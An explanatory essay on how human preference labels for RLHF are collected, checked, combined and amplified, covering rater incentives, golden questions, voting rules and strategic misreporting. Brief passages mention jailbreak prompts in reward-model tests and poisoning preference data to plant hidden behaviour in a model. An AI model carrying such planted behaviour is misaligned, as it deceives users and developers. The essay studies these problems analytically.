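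An hourly wage can also work like a fee per task. One Telus worker described a timer that credits raters with an estimated time for each task, however long the task takes. A worker who spends ten minutes checking a long video for rule violations may get paid for five. At $14 an hour, that is a flat fee of about $1.17 per video, which gives the rater the same reason to hurry as any other piece rate.

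### How a rater's background changes the label

Early evidence that labels depend on who gives them came from toxicity ratings, which developers use to build filters for offensive text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared raters with different identities and beliefs in two online studies. More conservative raters, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A popular automatic toxicity detector's ratings reflected only some of these perspectives.

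*PluriHarms* (2026) looked at how harmful people consider various prompts to an AI system. Liberal, male and more educated raters gave lower harm ratings, while people who used social media more or had seen more abuse online gave higher ones. Liberals were stricter than conservatives about racist language in the earlier study but more lenient about AI prompts in this one, so a developer can't correct for its raters' politics by assuming that one side always gives higher harm ratings. The traits also affected ratings in combination, so a team with the right numbers of women and graduates could still have the wrong number of women who are graduates.

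The choice of raters can shift the labels even if the instructions stay the same and every rater is honest. Suppose 70% of liberal raters and 40% of conservative raters prefer answer A to answer B. A team with equal numbers of each prefers A by 55 to 45, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score gap of 0.20. A team that is four-fifths liberal prefers A by 64 to 36, which gives a gap of 0.58. A vendor could easily end up with such a team by recruiting in university towns, without asking anyone about politics.

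### Dropping inconsistent raters

A developer might hope to avoid choosing between groups by keeping the most consistent raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tried this on the PluriHarms data, in which about 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. For each rater, the researchers divided the variation in scores for prompts on one theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater scored prompts on one theme no more uniformly than prompts picked at random. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio.

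The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this as the shift that filtering produces, but removing the less consistent half raises the pool's average by only about half the difference, or 6.6 points. The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulations in which five raters at a time judged each prompt. In the detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when the five came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts, which is still a large effect for a step that an engineer might regard as cleaning the data.

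A more serious problem is that the measure can mistake fine distinctions for inconsistency. A rater who considers some prompts about weapons dangerous and others harmless will score them very differently and look inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to everything that mentions a weapon will look consistent. Filtering may therefore remove raters who read closely and keep those who react to the topic, which could partly explain why the remaining labels were stricter. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves the reward model. In the same study, demographic, political and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it when hiring.

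### Hidden effort and the bonus

Some raters are inconsistent because they have no settled view, and others because they have stopped reading. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse what a company can do about carelessness when it can't see how much effort raters make. In one version of their model, a rater judges some of the tasks carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If 70% of careful raters prefer A, a rater who is careful half the time picks A 60% of the time, so random guessing shrinks the majority but doesn't reverse it.

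Hurried raters probably make systematic errors rather than random ones. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including a preference for longer answers and too much weight on how an answer begins. Tired or hurried raters may well rely more on such cues because they are quick to apply. Low effort would then give raters a shared bias towards long answers with strong openings.

Liu, Cai and colleagues use a principal-agent model, the economist's standard description of one party paying another for work it can't observe. The company moves first by announcing a contract with a base payment, plus a bonus for anyone who passes a test on n golden questions. The rater then chooses how careful to be, in order to maximise

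value of expected pay − cost of effort

while the company wants to maximise

value of the data − pay

Raters will leave unless they expect to do at least as well as they would elsewhere. The company also can't enforce a level of care it can't see, so it has to design the contract so that raters benefit most from taking the care it wants.

Suppose a test has 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 17. Each question offers two answers, so a rater who guesses is right half the time. We assume a careful rater is right 95% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company lengthens the test to 200 questions and keeps the pass mark at 85%.

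| Rater | Share right | Chance of 17 out of 20 | Chance of 170 out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every task | 95% | 98% | almost certain |
| Guesses on 10% of tasks | 90.5% | 88% | over 99% |
| Guesses on 40% of tasks | 77% | 29% | under 1% |
| Guesses on every task | 50% | 0.1% | practically none |

With the short test, the careful rater earns an average of $4.92 from a $5 bonus, and the one who guesses on 40% of tasks earns $1.46. Being careful is worthwhile only if it costs the rater less than the $3.46 difference. Someone who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere would make that much in about 14 minutes. If the test covers a batch of 100 tasks, that rater is better off guessing on 40 of them when a careful judgement takes more than about 21 seconds longer than a guess.

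Comparing two long answers properly takes much more time than that. If it took two extra minutes per task, the company would have to offer a bonus of about $29 to make full care more attractive than guessing on 40 tasks. Small lapses are more expensive to prevent than gross carelessness. To deter a rater from guessing on just 10 tasks, the company would have to offer about $50, which is as much as the rater would earn in the time it takes to do all 100 carefully.

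In the table, the longer test almost always catches the rater who guesses on 40% of tasks, but the rater who guesses on 10% is more likely to pass it than the shorter test. A long test removes most of the luck, so a rater can safely let their accuracy drop to just above the pass mark. The company can raise the mark until it is close to the level of care it wants, but careful raters will then sometimes fail through bad luck, and people who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that.

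Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, with the best all-or-nothing bonus, the remaining uncertainty about whether the desired rater passes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore reduces the uncertainty to about 42% of what it was. If the rater's level of care were fixed, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially, as in ordinary statistical testing. For example, if each 25 extra questions halved it, going from 25 to 100 would reduce it to an eighth. The result gives only the rate of improvement, so a company would still have to learn from experience how many questions it needs.

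### Choosing golden questions

The model implies that a good golden question should have a highly certain answer, because an employer can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one when careful people would split evenly. It should also look like an ordinary task, or raters will save their effort for the golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions, because raters can more easily learn to recognise a small set.

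To find suitable questions, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and select those on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They suggest that human experts check the selection. The method saves work, but a confident reward model may only have learned what earlier raters tended to prefer. If those raters shared a political outlook, some of their opinions could end up in the answer key.

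The researchers tested the second criterion with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for studies. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw them with an added line saying which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The safer answer was also fairly clear in the other seven pairs, so the researchers could use them to measure each person's accuracy.

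With disguised golden questions, people who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven tasks, against 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the openly labelled check, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions therefore separated good raters from poor ones better, by 11.1 points instead of 7, but over seven tasks that advantage is less than a third of one task per person. The experiment tested how well the checks sort raters only on questions chosen for having a clear answer. It also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because it offered everyone the same bonus.

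### Asking the same question twice

Employers often check raters by having an expert judge a sample of the same tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a question, a careful rater and a careful expert agree on it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone flipping a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On three of the four real datasets the paper examines, an expert would need to inspect at least 100 to 500 labels to judge one rater reasonably well, even under optimistic assumptions. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the rating, though their work would also need checking.

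Their alternative is to give raters some tasks twice and count how often the two judgements match. A guess matches half the time. A careful judgement matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for people who change their minds. For someone who is careful on a share θ of tasks,

probability of a match = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches 95% of the time and one who guesses on 40% of tasks matches 77%. These rates are the same as in the example with golden questions, so 20 repeats would separate the two raters equally well. Unlike golden questions, repeats need no answer key, so a conservative and a socialist can both pass by being consistent.

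Repeating comparisons to check a rater's consistency misses many problems. A rater who always picks the longer answer would choose the same answer each time, and so would one who deliberately misreports for political ends. Repeats also can't reveal that raters understand the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent.

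Conversely, some people fail because they have no opinion to repeat. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found a person in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. In one of the 14, the same person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind that day. Questions of political fairness have the same ambiguity, so δ is probably much higher for them than for questions with a clear answer. An employer who ignores this will mistake honest uncertainty for carelessness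 and punish it.

The paper recommends repeating 5–8% of a rater's tasks, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. It calculates that 500 repeats would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare ways of paying for the results. If pay rises in proportion to the share of matches, the company's loss from not seeing effort falls in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss falls at the slower rate described above. However, proportional pay gives the company less control over the exact level of care the rater chooses.

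### Time limits and unexplained penalties

Many respondents to the union survey would dispute the models' assumptions that raters know the contract and can choose to be careful. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. About 69% had to meet estimated times for tasks, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short for accurate work. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform, described getting five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran over the maximum time expired and paid nothing.

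One such project gave workers two hours to make an AI system misbehave. According to the same worker, people who failed earned nothing. Paying only for success gives workers a strong reason to report doubtful cases as successes or to repeat a trick that already works, which could mislead the developer about the model's weaknesses.

About 31% of respondents said that an employer had suspended them, and 88% of those workers went unpaid during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged violation of community guidelines. After a manager restored the account, the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that workers never learn why they were suspended because the platform fears helping scammers. That fear is reasonable, since published checks would be easy to evade, but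 the secrecy also prevents workers from correcting their mistakes.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, which has no union behind it, supports part of this account. It reports on 137 interviews that the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team held with data workers in Europe. Algorithms on their platforms decided who got a task and sometimes what it paid, and it was often unclear how. But the same research classes only about 8% of workers as completely dependent on data work, whereas 45% of the union's respondents had no other job. Fear of losing access may influence the union's respondents much more than it influences people who rate answers for some extra money.

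### Vendors and raters who use chatbots

Liu, Cai and colleagues model a company that deals directly with its raters. Most developers go through a vendor, so they also can't see how hard the vendor tries to get good labels. Lambert writes that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, and that some have advertised companies as clients that they had never worked for. After the first batches, the vendor's income depends on winning and completing large contracts. It gains from catching bad work only if the customer would otherwise notice.

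One worker told the union that the person in charge of all rating projects for Google had told workers at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet won the project. A former Outlier worker, a business specialist, complained that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. The worker said that managers often avoided handling appeals properly and told people to improve their average by doing more tasks because "it's a numbers game".

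A developer can check raters' work without relying on the vendor's report by mixing its own repeated tasks into each batch, asking for an anonymous code for each rater, and comparing the two judgements of each repeated task. It can also pay for results, but developers combine labels from many people with machine-written data before training, so they can't tell from a disappointing model whose labels were at fault.

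Time pressure also gives raters a reason to let a chatbot do the work, though the evidence on how common this is remains mostly anecdotal. *Ghost Workers* cites an interview in which Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said supervisors had told raters to "just ask Gemini", Google's own model, when they didn't know something. They could then finish in five minutes instead of doing an hour of research. If his account is accurate, the raters were following instructions, and checks designed to catch dishonest individuals would miss the cause.

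Developers already use AI judges openly, and they can choose, test and correct them. It is worse when a rater secretly uses a chatbot, because the developer pays for a human opinion and believes it has one. On political questions, the label may then contain an existing model's slant, which the next model learns as a human preference. The usual checks probably won't help much. A good chatbot should do well on golden questions that another model selected for being easy, and it will usually give the same judgement twice. Asking raters for a short reason with each choice might have exposed chatbot use a few years ago, but a chatbot can now write the reason too. Paying raters for the time that research takes would at least reduce the temptation to use one.

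### When checks teach raters the expected answer

Golden questions count any disagreement with the answer key as an error, which makes them risky for political answers. Suppose that two of the 20 questions in the earlier test ask which of two answers about immigration is fairer, and that the key records the majority's view. A careful rater who honestly takes the minority view on both must get at least 17 of the other 18 right to pass, which happens 77% of the time. An equally careful rater who agrees with the majority passes 98% of the time. With four such questions, the dissenter can't pass at all, because only 16 others remain. Dissenters can regain their chance of passing by guessing which answer is in the key, which takes no more effort than answering honestly.

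Dissenters then either adapt or lose their bonus and perhaps their access to work. If honest raters would split 60 to 40 and half of the minority learns to give the expected answer, the recorded split becomes 80 to 20, and the score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.39. Agreement between raters also rises, which the vendor can report as an improvement in quality. The size of this effect in commercial rating is unknown, but the conditions for it exist. A former Outlier worker said that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective". Raters who get no explanation for a rejected task have good reason to guess what the reviewer wanted.

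If developers leave politics out of the test, raters will take less care with political tasks once they notice that those tasks never count towards their bonus, and these are the tasks where a slant is hardest to detect. A better approach is to test raters on the facts in political tasks. For example, one of two answers about a tax law might give the wrong year or attribute the law to the wrong party, which a careful rater of any persuasion should catch. Developers can check value judgements by repeating tasks to see whether raters answer consistently, provided that the employer allows for some honest changes of mind.

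Raters should also be able to say they have no preference. Lambert describes early rating forms with an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, adding a "don't know" option to opinion surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Such an option costs money, because a tie takes as long to judge as a clear win but provides less information for training the reward model. It also lets careless raters avoid comparing the answers, so an employer would have to include some golden questions on which "no preference" is the wrong answer.

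## Combining judgements that conflict, some of them dishonest

Careful raters who feel no pressure to conform will still disagree, and a developer who wants a single reward model has to turn their judgements into one score for each answer. Most developers pool all the comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to them. This amounts to using a voting rule, though developers don't deliberately choose one, and as with most voting rules, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their judgements.

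### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they understood the instructions. It proves that a reward model trained on judgements affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

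In an election with three candidates, Borda count gives a candidate two points from each voter who ranks them first and one from each who ranks them second. Suppose 100 raters judge answers A, B and C. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60% of the raters put A first and A would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote.

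Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the same judgements gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% chose A. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

B is an acceptable choice, since nobody ranks it last, and a committee might well choose it. But the developer never decided to favour compromise answers over majority favourites. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning systems that combine people's preferences, An and Du (2026) note that reward models apply Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral about whose preferences should prevail.

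The winner also depends on which answers the raters see. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If raters compare only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. B overtakes A only because raters also compare B with C, and all 100 prefer B. A developer could change the result by adding weak answers to the comparisons, without changing the instructions and without anyone lying.

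### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so pooling them can badly fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and find the information slightly annoying, so they each lose 1 unit of benefit by seeing it, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it would add an average of 1.2 units per customer, but 80% of them prefer to leave it out, so the chatbot learns to do that.

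More data wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model ranks the answers correctly if the hidden differences between raters amount to similar random noise on every answer, but their differences over the Pell Grant aren't like that. The developer could ask raters how strongly they feel, but raters could exaggerate, and the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

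A more modest remedy is to detect the disagreement. The paper's method, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each answer a range of scores instead of one. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons come from raters who chose the more helpful answer and half from raters who chose the more harmless one. They didn't label the two halves for the reward model. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A developer could take such a drop as a sign that raters were applying different standards.

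The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. When the researchers instead judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, the best version reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell from 68% to 66%. A developer could use the same method to avoid political answers that some raters strongly dislike, though raters who learned of this would have a reason to overstate their dislike.

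### How lying changes the winner

In the example with A, B and C, the sixty raters who prefer A can get it by pretending to like B least. They can answer honestly about A and only have to choose C whenever they compare B with C.

| What the raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| The sixty falsely rank B last | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| The forty respond by falsely ranking C first | 120 | 40 | 140 | C |

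Twenty-one liars would be enough for A to win, because each lie takes a point from B and A is only 20 points behind. If all sixty lie, the forty can retaliate by claiming to like C best, which gets them their second choice instead of their last. C then wins, although all 100 raters prefer B to C. Each group acted sensibly given what the other was doing, but both would have been better off if everyone had told the truth.

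The lies work because the reward model lowers its estimate of B when B loses to C. A rater who only compares A with B can't exaggerate in a single judgement, because choosing A already helps it as much as one judgement can.

### How one rater can ruin the result

Some newer methods estimate a separate reward for each rater and then combine the rewards, which should protect minorities better than pooling everyone's judgements. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give a dishonest rater even more power.

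In their model, each of k raters judges n pairs of answers. Each answer is described by d numbers, which measure features such as how detailed or warm it is. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and the rater's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Honest raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their true weights. Strategic raters pick false weights and judge every pair as a person with those weights would. Raters care only about how the finished model behaves, while the developer wants the highest average reward across all raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever weights the others use.

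The paper gives an example with two raters and two features of an answer, which we can call detail and warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. But the rater who wants detail can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the other rater likes it. The two weights on warmth then cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The liar's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

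The damage can be far greater than the liar's gain. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about a catchphrase, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores almost 10 for accuracy. Answer B scores 0.1 for the catchphrase and almost 10 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater falsely reports a weight of 10 for rhyme, the highest the method allows, and B narrowly wins. The total reward falls from nearly 100 to 0.1, all of which goes to the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues show, in a general version of this case, that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

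They prove this for an algorithm called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each rater's rewards separately and adds them up. They also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the least satisfied rater. A single rater has less influence over a pooled reward model like InstructGPT's, where influence depends on the rater's share of the comparisons. That share may still be large on an obscure subject, since OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

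### Why strategyproof methods can perform badly

A better algorithm can't remove the problem without a trade-off. To show this, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat answers as candidates in an election. They suppose each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Any training method that raters can't manipulate would then also be a voting rule that voters can't manipulate.

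The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, covers voting rules that don't use chance and under which no voter can gain by lying about their preferences. Any such rule must either be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one particular voter, or allow no more than two candidates to win, however people vote.

Either kind of rule can produce very poor results. Suppose a method always obeys one of 40 raters, whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. Giving that rater their favourite produces a total reward of about 1, while their second choice would have produced nearly 40. If the method only ever picks from the same two answers, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. Obeying a randomly chosen rater doesn't solve the problem either. If all 40 raters have different favourites but share a second choice, the chosen favourite pleases one person, while the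 shared second choice would have almost fully satisfied them all.

In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method will therefore achieve at most 1/k of the reward that was possible with k raters, however many comparisons the developer collects. The theorem doesn't show how often such cases arise, and a team of raters who mostly agree would lose little.

### The median and its assumptions

Developers can get around this limit when opinions have a simple structure. Suppose three raters are deciding how to balance an answer about a new tax, on a scale from 0 (only its benefits) to 100 (only its costs). Their ideal points are 20, 30 and 70, so the mean is 40 and the median is 30. If the third rater reports 100 instead of 70, the mean rises to 50 but the median stays at 30.

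When the developer uses the median, the rater at 70 can't gain by lying. Any report above 30 leaves the result unchanged, and a report below 30 moves it further from 70. The rater at 20 can't gain by lying either, for the same reason in reverse, and the rater at 30 already has the result they want. When the developer uses the mean, the raters at 20 and 30 have good reason to respond to the third rater's exaggerated report of 100 by reporting 0. The mean is then about 33, and the developer learns hardly anything about what any of the raters think.

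Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this idea to answers with many features. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices.) The algorithm first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons and calculates how far off the estimates could be. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, so the algorithm scores each model using the median least favourable to it and picks the model with the highest score.

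The approach depends on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Raters can then vote separately on whether the model should have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by lying about one feature to influence another. In real answers, changing one feature often changes others. For example, adding evidence usually makes an answer longer, so a rater who wants brevity may have reason to misreport how much they value evidence. The proofs also assume that the developer already knows which features matter and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them.

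Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can create small opportunities to gain by lying. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the limits are:

most a rater can gain by lying ≈ √(d/n)

shortfall from the best possible model ≈ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. Each rater also has to judge a wide range of answers, including poor ones, because lying could push the model towards any of them.

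The shortfall is harder to reduce. To halve the part that depends on the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many raters, but this quadruples the other part. To halve that part too, from its original size, each rater must make 64 times as many comparisons, which is 256 times as many in total. These are upper limits, so the method may do better in practice, but the paper contains proofs rather than experiments.

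The median also ignores strength of feeling. According to the paper, the median approaches the average as more raters join, but this holds only when opinions are spread evenly around the average. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of the weights are −1 and 20% are +10. The average is +1.2 and the median is −1, and adding more customers will not close the gap. Using the median to protect against exaggeration therefore also reduces the influence of minorities who really do care more. Some proposals instead reward answers that opposing camps both accept, which gives a minority influence without measuring how strongly it feels.

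### Sampling answers instead of picking a winner

Raters gain from lying about B and C partly because the developer trains the model to find the highest-scoring answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof if the model instead chooses answers in the same proportions as the raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model chooses A 60% of the time. This is equivalent to picking a rater at random for each question and following their choice. Since any rater might be the one picked, none has a reason to name an answer other than the one they prefer.

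The result applies to choices between two answers, and requires that raters always pick the answer they like better and that users ask the same mix of questions the raters saw. Real raters waver, and one who would honestly choose A seven times out of ten can push the model further towards A by choosing it every time. Developers also seldom reproduce the raters' split in the model's answers, since a low β like OpenAI's turns a 60 to 40 vote into a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. Matching the vote would make a chatbot less consistent, since two users who asked the same political question could get opposite answers.

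Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a developer can settle each two-answer question by a separate majority vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. However, a language model can write an enormous number of answers to most questions, so it rarely has only two to choose from.

In theory, drawing raters at random can achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible benefit. This can happen when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, because the method mostly follows the slight preference. The researchers tested the method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers, with the chatbot data coming from 2,387 people. In all four datasets it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit, because this pattern of opinion didn't occur. In the chatbot data it still left some people worse off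 than a model choosing at random between the two answers would have, but so did ordinary pooled training and the model with the highest average benefit.

These calculations use simplified descriptions of people's preferences, with 15 features for the chatbot answers. They also assume the recorded choices were honest, so they measure how much would be lost by protecting against lying, not whether anyone lied.

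### Paying people to be honest

Economists often deal with dishonest reports by charging for them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose three hospital departments share a model and must choose between two versions. One department says version A is worth $50 to it, and the other two say version B is worth $20 each. The hospital picks A and charges the first department $40, which is what the others lose. If A was really worth $50 to that department, it comes out $10 ahead. If A was worth only $30, it has lost $10 by lying.

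*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the VCG mechanism to groups that pay for a shared model. The paper proves that, without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite. Under the adapted mechanism, each group does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the other groups do. This still holds approximately when the reports contain some error.

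VCG suits hospital departments better than it suits raters. A rater would have to put a dollar value on each possible change to a chatbot and then pay to influence it, perhaps out of a wage of $15 an hour. Wealthy people would have more say because they could bid more. Groups can also cheat together. If two departments each claim that A is worth $50 to them when it is worth $1, A would still win if either report were removed, so neither department pays anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

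Peer prediction pays raters instead of charging them, and it doesn't need an answer key. According to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the idea is that truthful and informative answers better predict what other people will say, so the developer pays raters according to how well their answers predict those of others. Simply paying for agreement, as some token networks do, would teach people in the minority to report the majority view. Peer prediction schemes try to avoid this by accounting for how common each answer is, so a surprising match can earn more than an expected one.

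The schemes are hard to apply to preference comparisons. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the original version requires the developer to know in advance how likely each answer is. The paper uses a language model to estimate this, which relies on what it calls a strong assumption about the model's accuracy. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes other obstacles. One scheme requires raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own, and earlier schemes that score raters across many tasks require the tasks to be statistically identical. *Carrot and Stick* drops that requirement for comparisons between pairs of items, but its tests use data on sushi preferences and data from the music site Last.fm, where people have little reason to deceive anyone.

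In all these schemes, honesty earns a rater the most only if the other raters are honest too. Raters who agree on their answers beforehand can predict one another's answers perfectly and may be paid well for it. The schemes also assume that raters want money. A rater willing to give up a $5 bonus to make a chatbot more conservative or more socialist can still lie, both under these schemes and under the bonus contracts that Liu and colleagues designed to reward careful work.

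### Do paid raters lie strategically?

The evidence that raters would gain by lying is much stronger than the evidence that they do lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues' strategic raters are hypothetical. Sun and colleagues report experiments with real language models in which raters would gain by misreporting, but the researchers supplied the false reports themselves. None of these papers documents a paid rater who misreported preferences to steer a commercial model. An and Du still list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

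The problem researchers have measured in real data is inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that developers should find out whether judgements are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. Some of its raters gave the same answer very different scores. They don't seem to have been scoring strategically, because a person trying to move a model in one direction would do better to be consistent.

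Most paid raters would also find it hard to manipulate the results. To lie effectively in the example with A, B and C, they would have to know that B was the main rival to A, roughly how others were voting and how the developer would combine the votes. Raters usually see only their own tasks, and a false answer could cost them a bonus if the task was a golden question. A rater with strong political views can influence the model more easily by honestly choosing the answers they agree with, which requires no knowledge of the method and breaks no rules.

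Strategic lying would be hard to detect, so the absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. A dishonest judgement looks just like an unusual opinion, and a company that caught a rater lying would have little reason to publicise it. The risk is probably greater when people can volunteer to influence a model and can coordinate, as in an open public consultation. Some people may also poison preference data to damage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it, and researchers usually study this separately from lying by raters who want the model to share their tastes.

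Researchers could test directly for strategic lying with an experiment. They could tell all the raters that their judgements will decide how a chatbot answers political questions, then tell half that the chatbot will follow a Borda count and the other half that it will follow one randomly chosen rater. If the two groups start with similar opinions, a clear difference between their answers would suggest that some raters were responding to the rule.

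## Training on the fitted reward: how rating errors grow

The developer now trains the language model to score well on a reward model that reflects the raters' honest opinions, their mistakes and any lies. This training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the language model. It can also reward traits that no rater meant to reward, and it can raise scores while making the answers worse.

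### From 55% of raters to 88% of answers

Suppose a user asks about rent control, and two answers are equally clear and accurate, but one is slanted in favour of landlords. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and 55% of raters prefer the slanted one. The score gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, so the ideal trained model gives the slanted answer exp(0.20/β) times as often as the other.

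| β | Odds of the slanted answer | Share of answers that are slanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02, as for InstructGPT | about 23,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

Developers typically set β, the weight on the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If β is 0.1 and all four answers start out equally likely, the ideal trained model gives the minimum wage answer about 25,000 times as often as the education and job training answer. Without a KL penalty, the ideal model always gives the top-scoring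 answer, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

The slant is much harder to detect in the labels than in the trained model. If an auditor reads 100 comparisons and finds 55 votes for the slanted answer, that is weak evidence of a slant, because raters with no preference would produce at least 55 such votes 18% of the time. But someone who asks the trained model the question ten times will usually get the slanted answer at least eight times.

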